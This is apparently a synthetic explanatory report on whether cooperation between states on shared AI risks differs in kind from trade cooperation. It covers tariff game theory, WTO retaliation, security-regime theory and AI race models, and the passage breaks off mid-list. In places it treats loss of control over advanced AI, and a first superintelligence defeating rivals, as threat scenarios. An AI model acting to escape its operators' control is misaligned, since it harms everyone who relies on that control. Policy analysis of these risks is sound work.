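# Does cooperation on shared AI risks differ in kind from trade cooperation between states?

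## What is being compared, and how trade agreements hold together

Governments cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) through agreements, shared procedures and informal understandings that try to limit the technology's dangers. Most of this cooperation is recent, whereas governments have cooperated on trade for much longer. Since 1947 they have had a standing forum for trade, first under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and then, from 1995, in the World Trade Organization (WTO). This history makes trade a natural comparison for what rival states might achieve on AI.

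In a speech on 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed both a US–China dialogue to guard against "shared risks" from advanced AI and tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The tariff cuts are commercial cooperation, in which states exchange market access or other economic concessions, and each keeps its commitments because the other can withdraw its concessions. The AI dialogue aims at shared-risk cooperation, in which states take joint or matching action to avoid a harm that would fall on all of them.

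Analysts disagree about whether cooperation on shared AI risks differs in kind from trade cooperation. Some say it does, because a catastrophe caused by AI would hurt every state, so each has reason to prevent it whatever its rival does, and trading concessions has little role. Others see only a difference of degree, because governments still weigh what they give against what they get and still fear cheating, though more is at stake. Another group classes AI with arms control as security cooperation, which the political scientists Charles Lipson and Robert Jervis had already distinguished from economic cooperation during the Cold War. If this group is right, cooperation on AI does differ from trade cooperation, but in a way that diplomats have long known.

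This report considers four kinds of shared AI risk. People could use AI to help make biological, chemical or other weapons capable of mass casualties. Developers could lose control of a system, so that it acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it. AI in military warning or command systems could misread an event and start an escalation that no government chose. AI-driven attacks or failures could disable power grids, hospitals, banks or widely used software. Some of these risks are shared more than others. A government might hope to attack a rival's infrastructure without being harmed itself, but it could hardly confine the effects of a loss of control to a rival.

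### Four tests

In this report, two forms of cooperation differ in kind if the problems they address have different structures, or if different things can enforce the agreements. If only the size of the stakes differs, the difference is one of degree. Four questions help to tell the two apart.

1. Can those who contribute deny the benefit to a state that does not? If they can, membership is itself a reward. If they cannot, each state has a reason to leave the work to others, a difficulty that economists study under the heading of public goods.
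2. Can a state answer a breach afterwards with a proportionate withdrawal? It must still be in a position to act, and it must have something to withdraw whose loss hurts the offender by roughly the right amount.
3. Can the other side see a breach in time? "In time" means before the harm is irreversible, or before the cheat has an advantage that no later reply can remove.
4. Is the restraint worth having even if the other side does not return it? Where it is, a state can act alone, and most of the worry about cheating disappears.

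The questions about exclusion and unreturned restraint concern the structure of the problem, and those about withdrawal and detection concern enforcement. If all four have the same answers for another area of cooperation as for trade, that area differs from trade only in degree, even if the losses at stake are far larger.

The question about unreturned restraint rests on a distinction between harmony and cooperation that the political scientist Keohane (1984) drew in *After Hegemony*. In harmony, each government's self-interested policy happens to serve the others, so nobody has to adjust. Governments cooperate when their policies conflict, or might, and they change them to suit one another. If every state took the same AI precaution for its own reasons, whatever the others did, they would be acting in parallel, which is closer to harmony than to cooperation. Keohane warned, though, that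 trade also looks harmonious to a naive observer, since consumers gain from cheap imports and producers from wider markets. Governments still quarrel over trade because some industries are hurt by the adjustment and press for protection. The fact that states want the same outcome is therefore weak evidence that they have nothing to bargain about.

### Why a large state can gain from a tariff

Trade quarrels also have a source outside domestic politics: a large importing country can gain from a tariff at its partner's expense. Suppose a country buys machine parts at a world price of $100 and imposes a tariff of $10. If the country is small, foreign producers go on charging $100, buyers at home pay $110, and the country's own citizens bear the whole tariff. If the country buys a large share of world output, its buyers' reduced orders leave exporters with stock they cannot sell, and the world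 price drops, say to $94. Home buyers now pay $104, the treasury collects $10 on each part, and foreign producers have in effect paid $6 of it. As long as the volume of trade does not fall too far, the importing country gains overall, but its partner loses more than the importing country gains.

The partner can put a matching tariff on the first country's exports. The two gains then roughly cancel, and both countries lose the benefits of the trade that no longer takes place. Both are worse off than under low tariffs, yet neither would gain by lowering its own tariff alone.

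In *The Design of Trade Agreements*, Bagwell and Staiger (2016) regard this shifting of costs onto foreigners as the main reason for trade agreements. A government may also want tariffs for domestic reasons, but it can pursue those without a foreign partner. An agreement removes the part of the tariff that exists because foreigners bear some of its cost. Bagwell and Staiger tested this idea on 16 countries that joined the WTO in its first decade, assuming that each had to cut its tariffs from the level it would have chosen freely to an efficient level in order to join. The cuts were largest where the estimated power to shift costs was greatest, and this pattern held up under several statistical checks.

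The standard version of the theory does not explain why WTO rules prohibit export subsidies on manufactured goods, since in that model such subsidies benefit the trading partner. Economists recognise that trade agreements may have a second purpose, which is to let a government commit itself in its dealings with its own private sector.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the shadow of the future

Game theorists call the tariff problem a prisoner's dilemma. In the story that Keohane retells, a prosecutor questions two accomplices separately. If both stay silent, each serves thirty days. If both confess, each serves a year. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves five years. Whatever the other does, each serves less time by confessing, so both confess and serve a year. In the tariff problem, states cooperate by keeping tariffs low and defect by raising them. More generally, to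 defect is to break an agreement or fail to reciprocate the other side's restraint.

The table gives illustrative payoffs for this game and for a close relative, the trust game, also known as the stag hunt.

| What the two states do | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the trust game |
|---|---|---|
| This state defects, the other cooperates | 5 | 3 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
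| This state cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state scores 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if its partner cooperates, and 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if its partner defects. In a single round it therefore does better to defect, however confident it is that its partner will cooperate. The trust game swaps the two highest numbers, so that cooperating with a cooperative partner scores 5 and defecting scores 3. Each state now does best by matching what its partner does, so it needs confidence in its partner more than it needs a threat. With these numbers, it does better to cooperate if it thinks the chance that its partner will cooperate is above one in three.

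In another variation from Keohane, the two prisoners belong to the Mafia and know that an informer can expect to die, so silence is the better choice whatever the partner does. The prosecutor's offer is the same, but the prisoners' circumstances have changed the payoffs. Depending on the circumstances, then, restraint may not benefit a party in itself, may benefit it only if the other side is also restrained, or may benefit it whatever the other side does. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which of these cases describes the governments concerned.

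Trading states meet again and again, and this changes the calculation even if the payoffs stay put. Let the discount factor, written δ, be the value that a government places today on a payoff of 1 in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower for an impatient government or for one that expects the relationship to end. The weight that later dealings carry in a present decision is the shadow of the future. Suppose each state keeps its tariffs low until the other cheats, and thereafter keeps them high for good. Steady cooperation is worth

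3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which rearranges to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A government with a discount factor of 0.8 would get 15 from cooperating and 9 from cheating, so it cooperates. With a discount factor of 0.3, it would get about 4.3 from cooperating and about 5.4 from cheating, so it cheats.

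The same formula gives "difference in degree" an exact meaning. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand leaves the threshold at 0.5, because the threshold changes only when the payoffs change relative to one another. If mutual defection were less harmful, with a payoff of 2 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to about 0.67.

Delay also raises the minimum δ. If a state can cheat for *k* rounds before the other side notices or can respond, it collects 5 each round, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. That requires a δ of at least about 0.71 for two rounds and about 0.89 for six.

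Permanent reprisal is harsher than anything trade law allows. A milder strategy is tit for tat, the simplest form of reciprocity, in which a state starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. A state that cheats can return to good terms by accepting one bad round, so it earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. Tit for tat deters this only if δ is at least two-thirds, which means states must value the future more than they would under permanent reprisal. Keohane cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who found that tit for tat does well in a variety of situations when players value the future enough.

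Cooperation can also fail when both sides know which round is the last. Neither side has future cooperation to lose in that round, so both cheat. Cooperating in the round before it would not change that, so both cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Keohane, following the political theorist Russell Hardin, doubted that real players would reason this way over a very long series, and trade has no set end date in any case.

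### Why states build institutions around the bargain

Keohane explains why governments pay for treaties, secretariats and annual meetings even if repetition and retaliation can sustain cooperation. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that parties can bargain their way to an efficient result without any authority over them if the law settles who is liable for harm, everyone has full information, and bargaining costs nothing. None of these conditions holds between states. Governments therefore create what Keohane calls international regimes, which are sets of principles, rules and procedures for a given subject, to partly make up for the missing conditions.

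A regime defines in advance what counts as a breach, and it gives governments better information about whether others comply. It also brings many subjects into one forum, which makes it easier to exchange a concession on one subject for a concession on another (issue linkage). In Keohane's example, a country's manufacturers of nuts and bolts want import quotas. Their government might well agree if it considered only nuts and bolts, but the quotas would violate the GATT, and other members could respond by making it harder for the country to sell its semiconductors abroad.

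Information matters most in this account. Keohane borrows the economist George Akerlof's analysis of used cars, in which buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a low price for every car, so owners of good cars stop selling. Governments that keep their decision-making closed face the same problem. They may intend to honour an agreement but be unable to convince their partners, who then give the promise less weight or refuse the deal.

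He doubted that trade agreements held together mainly through retaliation. Members had used the GATT's provisions for it only once by the early 1980s, and without effect. Retaliating also hurts the state that does it, and when a breach does a little harm to many countries, none of them has much reason to act. Reputation partly makes up for this, because a bad one harms only the offender, by making other governments less willing to make agreements with it. And since regimes are hard to build, governments often keep to the rules of an imperfect one for fear of ending up with none.

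### How WTO members retaliate

Two principles govern the exchange of concessions. Most-favoured-nation treatment requires a member to charge all other members the same tariff. Reciprocity, in Bagwell and Staiger's definition, means tariff changes that raise a country's imports and exports by equal values. Records of the Torquay negotiations of 1950–51 show how closely governments tracked what they gave and received. The United States was holding separate, simultaneous talks with 24 partners. When its talks with Britain broke down, the others withdrew some of their offers to the United States, apparently because they had expected to benefit indirectly from a US–British deal.

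Since 1995, the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding has set out a procedure for retaliation. A member may not judge its own case, so it takes its complaint to a panel. The members, sitting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt the panel's report unless a party appeals or all of them agree to reject it. A member found in breach then has a reasonable period to comply, which as a guideline should not exceed 15 months. If it doesn't comply, the two sides negotiate compensation. If they can't agree, the complainant can ask for permission to suspend concessions, starting in the sector where the breach occurred. The amount suspended "shall be equivalent to the level of the nullification or impairment", meaning the benefit the complainant has lost. An arbitrator settles any dispute over the amount, and the suspension must end once the offending measure is removed.

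A dispute over Spanish olives shows how much retaliation can be authorised and how long that can take. The European Union filed its complaint against US duties in 2019, according to MLex's *WTO arbitrator rules against US Commerce in ripe olives case* (2025). After a 2024 review found that Washington had not corrected the duties, the EU asked to retaliate by €31.5 million a year, while the United States called anything above €6.1 million excessive, Olive Oil Times reported. Both sides accepted that retaliation should match the harm, and US lawyers told the arbitrator that its only task was to determine whether the EU's proposal did so, according to USTR's *Closing Statement of the United States of America* (2025). The arbitrator settled on $13.64 million, and WTO members authorised the EU to retaliate up to that sum on 19 December 2025, nearly seven years after the complaint, according to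 the WTO (2025). If one round of the tariff game lasts a year, the condition given above requires a discount factor of at least about 0.91 for a delay of seven rounds.

The olives case got that far only because the United States did not appeal. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven. Since before December 2019, the United States has refused to let WTO members fill its vacancies, arguing that the tribunal had exceeded its mandate. Members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can appeal to the empty tribunal and halt the case before it reaches authorised retaliation. Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void". Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that the WTO's director of legal affairs counted 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year.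 One came from the United States itself, which appealed in February 2026 against a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

The deadlock had not eased by late 2026. On 25 September the United States blocked the selection of new Appellate Body members for the hundredth time (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026), and in October the General Council closed without a decision on reform (McLoone, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*, 2026). As a substitute, other members have set up an interim arrangement under which they send appeals to arbitration. By September it had 62 participants, covering over 60% of world trade (McLoone, *Cambodia Joins WTO Appeal Arbitration Arrangement*, 2026). It had resolved only two appeals by March, but the WTO's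 director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, argued that its value lay in participants' promise not to appeal into the void (EIN Presswire, *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*). Governments also still bring cases, and had brought 55 between the start of the paralysis and October 2026 (The Jakarta Post, *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform*, 2026).

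The deadlock has weakened the legal limits on retaliation more than the capacity to retaliate. A government with a stalled ruling can still raise its tariffs, but it does so without permission and without an arbitrator's ceiling. In 2025 the United States and China waited for neither and raised tariffs on each other to a level that Bessent compared to a trade embargo. China later responded to new US export restrictions with sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers find hard to replace. The two leaders then reached a truce, which Bessent called an equilibrium that could hold for the next twelve months, in an interview summarised by the Greek site Euro2day in *Η Κίνα έκανε «πραγματικό λάθος» με τις σπάνιες γαίες*. Reciprocity worked in this case without a court, but at a far higher cost than in the dispute over a few million dollars' worth of olives.

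### Trade on the four tests

Members of a trade agreement can deny its benefits to a state that does not contribute. Keohane points out that GATT members could refuse most-favoured-nation treatment to countries that would not accept the rules. Exclusion is less complete among members, since one that offers little still receives the tariff cuts that others negotiate. The negotiators at Torquay knew this and adjusted their offers accordingly.

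Trade also makes it unusually easy for a state to withdraw concessions in proportion to the harm after another state breaks an agreement. States can set tariffs at any level, both sides can estimate the harm in money, and exporters who lose sales can usually resume them once the tariff is removed. The injured state survives the breach and can retaliate, though doing so raises prices for its own consumers, and a small economy may import too little for its tariffs to have much effect. Lawful retaliation now depends on the losing state's consent, at least outside the interim arrangement, because that state can block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body.

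Most breaches of trade agreements are easy to see. A tariff works only if customs officers collect it, and the exporters who pay it have reason to complain. Subsidies and tax credits are harder to judge, because states often disagree about whether they are breaches at all. Keohane describes how governments in the 1970s and 1980s got around the GATT without openly violating it, by negotiating "voluntary" limits on exports. Still, discovering a breach late is seldom disastrous in trade, because the harm accumulates slowly and the injured side can still respond.

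The hardest of the four questions to answer for trade is whether a state benefits from restraint when no other state returns it. A large state can push part of its tariff onto foreigners, so it loses income if it shows restraint alone, and the prisoner's dilemma applies. A small state's tariff falls on its own buyers, so to raise national income it should open its market whatever its partners do. Even a large state's consumers gain from cheaper imports, and a government that cared more about them than about protected industries might cut some tariffs unasked. Because unreturned restraint can benefit some states in trade, evidence that some states take AI precautions alone, for their own benefit, would not be enough to set AI apart. The precautions would also have to benefit large states, which have the most to gain from being alone in ignoring them.

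## Why security agreements are harder than trade agreements

Governments have written extensive rules for their economic dealings and far fewer for their security. *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, a 1984 paper by the political scientist Charles Lipson, explains this by how much harder it can be to respond to cheating on security. A state whose trade partner cheats loses some export sales and then raises its own tariffs, but a state that disarms while a rival secretly keeps its weapons may never get the chance to respond.

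Lipson thought that anarchy, the usual explanation, only partly explained why security agreements are harder than trade agreements. No government stands above states to enforce their promises in either field, yet states cooperate a great deal on trade. Lipson therefore compared the choices states face in each field and what they expect each other to do. Both fields can produce a prisoner's dilemma, and repetition can in principle sustain cooperation in either, as it does with tariffs, but tit for tat depends on prompt retaliation.

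Security agreements are harder to sustain because a state that cooperates while its partner does not can suffer an immediate and grave loss, which may leave it unable to retaliate. It therefore has to know early what its partner is doing, and poor monitoring is itself dangerous, whereas a trading state that discovers a breach late has mostly lost money. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that conditions favour cooperation most when a state suffers little if others cheat it but loses a great deal in the long run if cooperation breaks down. Lipson thought such conditions were more common in economics. He also noticed that fear reinforced itself. As each superpower grew more afraid of a pre-emptive strike, cooperation on strategic weapons became harder, just when both needed it most.

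### How much trust a state needs

The tariff payoffs can show how much the loss from being cheated matters. Suppose a state has a discount factor of 0.9 and does not know which of two kinds of partner it faces. One kind cooperates until the state cheats, then defects permanently. The other kind cheats in every round. The state can start by cooperating and switch to permanent defection if its partner cheats, or it can defect from the start. The table gives the total value of each choice.

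| The state's choice | Partner cooperates until crossed | Partner always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Start by cooperating | 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Defect from the start | 5 + 9 = 14 | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 |

Let *p* be the chance that the partner is the willing kind. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) ≥ 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to 16*p* ≥ 1 − *p*, or *p* ≥ 1/17. A chance of about 6% is enough. The state can afford to be trusting, since a cheat costs it a single point, whereas driving away a willing partner costs it 16.

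Suppose the payoff for being cheated is −100 instead of 0. Starting by cooperating with a cheat then brings −100 + 9 = −91, and the condition becomes 16*p* ≥ 101(1 − *p*). The state must see at least a 101/117 chance, or about 86%, that its partner is not a cheat. The order of the four outcomes has not changed, and a state that was sure of its partner would still compare 30 with 14. Retaliation can still enforce the agreement, so this is a difference of degree, but it is large enough to stop two rivals with ordinary doubts about each other from cooperating.

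The same loss can prevent cooperation in the trust game, even though both sides would rather cooperate. In a single round with the payoffs given earlier, a state needed to believe that the chance of the other side cooperating was above one in three. If it would lose 100 by being cheated, it needs to believe that the chance is above about 98%. Jervis made this point about the original stag hunt story, arguing that a hunter who will starve without food today may chase a rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

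If one defection can be decisive, an agreement differs in kind from a trade agreement, and not only in how much trust it requires, because the threat of retaliation no longer enforces it. Suppose that a state which cheats a cooperating partner collects 5 in that round and every later one, while the victim gets 0 and can do nothing about it. Cheating a willing partner is then worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, against 30 for cooperating. With a partner that always cheats, defecting brings 10 and cooperating brings 0. Defecting is better in both cases, so it is better at every value of *p*. Giving future rounds more weight doesn't change this, because 5/(1 − δ) is larger than 3/(1 − δ) at every δ. The four totals are the single-round payoffs multiplied by ten, so the states face the same choice as in a one-off game, and reciprocity can't support cooperation.

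The result holds only if the winner keeps its gain. If cheating brought 5 once and nothing afterwards, a patient state would prefer the 30 it gets from continued cooperation. In an intermediate case, the victim might be unable to retaliate for several rounds, then recover, after which both states defect. With a discount factor of 0.9, reciprocity can still sustain cooperation if the cheat's lead lasts six rounds, but not if it lasts seven. In this example, whether the difference is one of kind or degree therefore depends on how long the cheat can escape retaliation, not on how much the victim loses. The cheat must also prefer winning to cooperating. With trust-game payoffs, a decisive defection would bring 3 a round to a state that could have had 5, so it would have no reason to defect against a partner it trusted.

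### Why security regimes are rare

Jervis (1982), in *Security regimes*, gave three reasons why states find it harder to establish regimes for security than for economic affairs. Many security concerns are competitive by nature, the problems are unforgiving, and a state cannot easily tell how much security it has or needs.

The competition comes partly from what Jervis and others call the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. Each government could fear the other's ships even if neither wanted a war.

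Nobody can settle how much security is enough the way an arbitrator settled the value of the lost olive sales. At a naval conference in 1930, Japan wanted 70% of the American strength in heavy cruisers and the United States offered 60%. The Japanese spokesman argued that the ten-point difference would make an American attack possible, and American naval officers agreed that the lower ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its own waters.

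Jervis found one exception in the Concert of Europe, through which the great powers consulted one another after Napoleon's defeat. Its members restrained themselves sharply, expected the others to do the same, and took a broader and longer view of their interests than usual. So reciprocity can sustain security cooperation among rivals. Jervis did not think US–Soviet relations in his own time had reached that point, because the two sides' restraint still followed directly from their power and interests.

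The exception may be narrow. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, cites a later article in which Jervis argued that concerts arise only after a great war against a state that threatened to dominate the others. Humphreys objects that this seems to rule out building a concert to prevent such a war. Lindley points out that historians and political scientists also disagree about what the Concert of Europe achieved, including whether it promoted peace.

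### What makes security cooperation easier

The difficulty varies widely between periods and between states, and Jervis's 1978 article is largely about why. Vulnerability matters most. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of having to guess. After 1815, Britain could watch a disturbance on the Continent develop before deciding whether to act. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that revolutions abroad would spread, so it claimed a right to intervene early in other states.

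Inspection and splitting a large exchange into smaller ones both help when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. In the example above, if the two states begin with a trial round at one-hundredth of full scale, a state that is cheated in the trial loses 1 instead of 100. The required chance that the partner is willing to cooperate falls from 86% to about 5%, because a partner that always cheats reveals itself while the loss is small. A more cunning partner would behave well in the trial and cheat afterwards, so small steps give less protection against a patient adversary.

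Military technology matters too. If defending is easier than attacking, a state can make itself much safer while making its neighbours only slightly less safe. Before 1914 most governments believed that an attacker would win quickly, so they armed heavily and felt strong pressure to move first. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, and between the wars Britain and France expected defenders to have the advantage and were more relaxed. That made an accidental war less likely but did not stop Germany from looking for ways around the defences.

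A state can also reassure others if its defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A state cannot invade with fortifications, although they can free its army to attack elsewhere. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American fleet, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could then protect its home waters but could not defeat the American fleet far from them. When states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, peaceful governments can recognise one another and get warning when a rival starts preparing to attack.

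### Bargaining comes before enforcement

Lipson and Jervis both looked for differences between fields. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that scholars were wrong to ask which simple game each field resembles. In any field, governments can write an agreement in many ways and disagree about which version they want, so they must settle the terms before anyone can keep or break them. Arms control and trade therefore share a structure in which states first bargain and then enforce.

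In Fearon's model, two states must choose between two possible deals, and each prefers a different one. Each holds out, hoping the other will concede, and meanwhile both go without the benefits of cooperation. Once one concedes, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma on the agreed terms, and if either cheats, cooperation ends permanently. As in the tariff game, patience and quick detection make the agreement easier to enforce. A lopsided deal between equally powerful states is harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat.

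When states care more about the future, agreements are easier to enforce but can take longer to reach. A state that expects a deal to last for decades gains more from better terms and loses less by waiting for them. Fearon gave an example in which the harm from having no agreement is large compared with the difference between the possible deals. If leaders discount the future by 10% a year, the average delay in the model's least efficient equilibrium is one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is about 63%. If they discount it by only 2%, the average delay by his formula is five years, and the chance of agreement within a year is about 18%. Fearon acknowledged that the effect is less certain if the states can also propose compromises.

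His trade evidence fits the model well. Each of the last three GATT rounds before he wrote stalled mainly over who would make the concessions, and less over monitoring and enforcement. The decisive offers in the Kennedy Round came in May 1967, shortly before the US government's authority to negotiate expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

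Fearon himself said, however, that studying negotiations can mislead. Governments that expect an agreement to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously, so the cases where cheating matters most may never be negotiated. He therefore looked at US–Soviet arms control across the 1950s and 1960s as well as at individual treaties. Talks in the 1950s, when Moscow refused inspections on its soil, were not serious. The two sides bargained seriously where each could check on the other, first over a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and later over missiles that satellites could count, and by then they mainly disagreed about numbers.

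Fearon argued that bargaining was still the larger obstacle in the 1950s. In a memorandum of June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. Fearon read this as a decision to accept an arms race in the hope of better terms later. His reading is persuasive, but it doesn't show that Washington could have enforced a good agreement if Moscow had offered one.

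Fearon allowed that the problems of bargaining and enforcement take different forms in different fields. In his model, whether an agreement can be enforced depends partly on how long it takes a state to detect a breach and respond to it. A decisive defection leaves the other state permanently unable to respond. This is equivalent to an endless delay, so no agreement that a state would gain by breaking can be enforced. He described such a case in civil wars, where a faction that gains power can eliminate its opponents or permanently weaken them, leaving nobody to retaliate if it breaks a power-sharing deal.

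His condition also omits the loss a state suffers when it is cheated, which worried Lipson and Jervis most. That loss is one of the model's payoffs, but it does not affect whether an agreement is enforceable, because neither state doubts that the other will keep a deal it gains from keeping. The 86% threshold above applies only when a state has such doubts, as rivals usually do.

Even if Fearon's argument holds, then, trade and security agreements still differ in how they can be enforced. He was right that arms negotiators haggle much as trade negotiators do, and that a failed negotiation does not prove that anyone feared cheating. But agreements can differ in kind because of what can enforce them, and a state that breaks a security agreement may put itself beyond retaliation, which seldom happens in trade.

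### Where AI falls

AI resembles security more than trade in that rivals can see little of each other's conduct. A tariff becomes visible as soon as customs officers charge it. Developers often have to test an AI system to learn what it can do, and a foreign government cannot find this out from a satellite photograph of their data centre. Jervis expected peaceful states to get warning of an attack because building offensive weapons almost always takes time and is hard to disguise. Large data centres fit that description because they take years to build and use a great deal of electricity, but better training methods do not. A government that had promised to keep its systems below a certain level of capability could therefore break the promise by improving its software, without constructing new buildings.

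Offensive systems would also be hard to distinguish from defensive ones. A system that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the intruders who exploit them, so a government that builds one to protect its hospitals may alarm its rivals. Jervis classed weapons that depend on surprise as almost always offensive, and an attack through a flaw the victim has not yet found depends on surprise.

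The possibility of a sudden lead could make AI agreements differ from trade agreements in kind, not only in degree. If capable systems speed up the development of better ones, a state that breaks a limit on development might pull ahead and stay there, and its rival's threat to resume development would do little to deter it. If others could match the advance within months, the breach would still harm them, but they could respond. No state has yet turned a lead in AI into lasting control over its rivals, so the claim that such a breach would be decisive remains a forecast.

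How much a state risks if a rival doesn't cooperate depends on what they have agreed to. A government that reports AI accidents to a rival and gets no reports in return has given away some information, but it can stop reporting. If a rival breaks a promise not to use AI against power grids, the damage could be severe and the victim might need time to identify the attacker, but the victim could usually still retaliate. A limit on the most capable systems carries the greatest risk, because a state that complies alone might fall behind permanently.

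On Fearon's account, governments that doubt they could enforce such a limit will discuss how to monitor one, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. Better monitoring would make serious bargaining possible, but a government that expected its lead to grow would then have the same reason to hold out that Dulles had in 1955.

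## When a disaster would hit both sides

Even a state that expected to gain a permanent lead by breaking a limit on AI might have a reason to keep to it. If racing ahead could produce a system that nobody can control, it could ruin the winner along with the loser. If the chance of that were large enough, cheating would be against the state's own interest even if nobody retaliated. This is the best argument that cooperation on AI differs in kind from cooperation on trade, where a large country that cheats on a tariff agreement has little to fear except its partners' response.

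The argument depends on four premises. A loss of control must harm the winner of the race as well as the loser. The harm must be large compared with the gains from winning. Racing must make a loss of control more likely than restraint would. Finally, governments must believe all this, since they act on the risks they perceive.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons to think that racing raises the risk. Developers in a race have less time for safety research and divert money from it. They also become more secretive, and rival countries find it harder to work on safety together. Since one careless developer could cause the disaster, the most reckless one may decide the outcome for everyone.

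Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in 2024. He wrote that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it at the critical moment and spend the time on safety, so the United States should race to build that lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed that Washington would care enough about safety to slow down and that China would not go to war first to stop the United States. In a close race, the United States would also have no lead to give up.

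### A worked example

In a simplified example devised for this report, two equally capable states each choose whether to race towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task, or pause until they can build it safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of eventually building the first safe system, so a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each. A state that races always beats one that pauses. But each racer has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the other, and a catastrophe means a loss of C for each state.

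If one side pauses, the other gets 0.85 − 0.15C by racing and 0.5 by pausing too. Racing is therefore better for it only if C is below 0.35/0.15, or about 2.33.

If both states race, each has a 0.5 × 0.85² = 0.361 chance of winning without a catastrophe, and the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 0.2775. If winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe does harm C, the expected value of racing is 0.361 − 0.2775C. A state that pauses while its rival races loses but still faces the rival's 15% risk, so its expected value is −0.15C. Racing is the better choice only if C is below 0.361/0.1275, or about 2.83.

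| Cost of catastrophe | Best reply to a pausing rival | Best reply to a racing rival | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| C below 2.33 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| C from 2.33 to 2.83 | Pause | Race | Trust game |
| C above 2.83 | Pause | Pause | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |

C measures how far a catastrophe falls below defeat, relative to the gap between defeat and victory. At the boundary of 2.33, a catastrophe is 2.33 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Human extinction seems bad enough to meet that requirement easily.

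The boundary, however, depends heavily on the assumed risk. If each racer had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a state would gain by racing against a pausing rival until C reached 9, and at 1% it would gain until C reached 49. In every case, the trust game covers a range of C only 0.5 wide. Even within that range, a state needs some confidence in its rival. With a 15% risk and C at 2.5, it should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to pause.

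The result that pausing can be best whatever the rival does assumes that a second racer adds a second chance of disaster. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes instead that the first ASI defeats or prevents any later one, so only the winner's system can cause the catastrophe. A state that pauses while its rival races then does nothing to reduce the danger and guarantees its own defeat. With that change, the example above becomes a trust game at every C over 2.33, and pausing is never the best reply to a rival that races, however bad the catastrophe. Its author acknowledges in a comment that pausing alone could become the best policy if the loser's system could also cause a disaster.

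### From an early race model to the four "worlds"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later work on AI races builds on. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can move ahead by taking fewer precautions. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, which runs from 0 to 1.

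A disaster is therefore never worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy, which corresponds to C = 0 in the worked example. Even so, teams do not always race recklessly. When two teams have capabilities between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 50% chance of disaster at full enmity and zero at half that level, because a team that minds losing less will take fewer risks to win.

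If both teams know both capabilities, those figures rise to 67% and 42%. A leader who can see a rival close behind has reason to cut precautions, whereas teams that know neither capability cannot react to a narrow lead. This complicates the lesson from trade, where information about compliance makes agreements easier to keep. Inspectors who check a limit on AI might learn both whether a rival is complying and how close it is to winning.

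Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow a catastrophe to be worse than any defeat. Two states each choose once, between racing and pausing, and four quantities determine what they should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the lead of one state (the frontrunner) over the other (the laggard) in such things as computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 for equal rivals.
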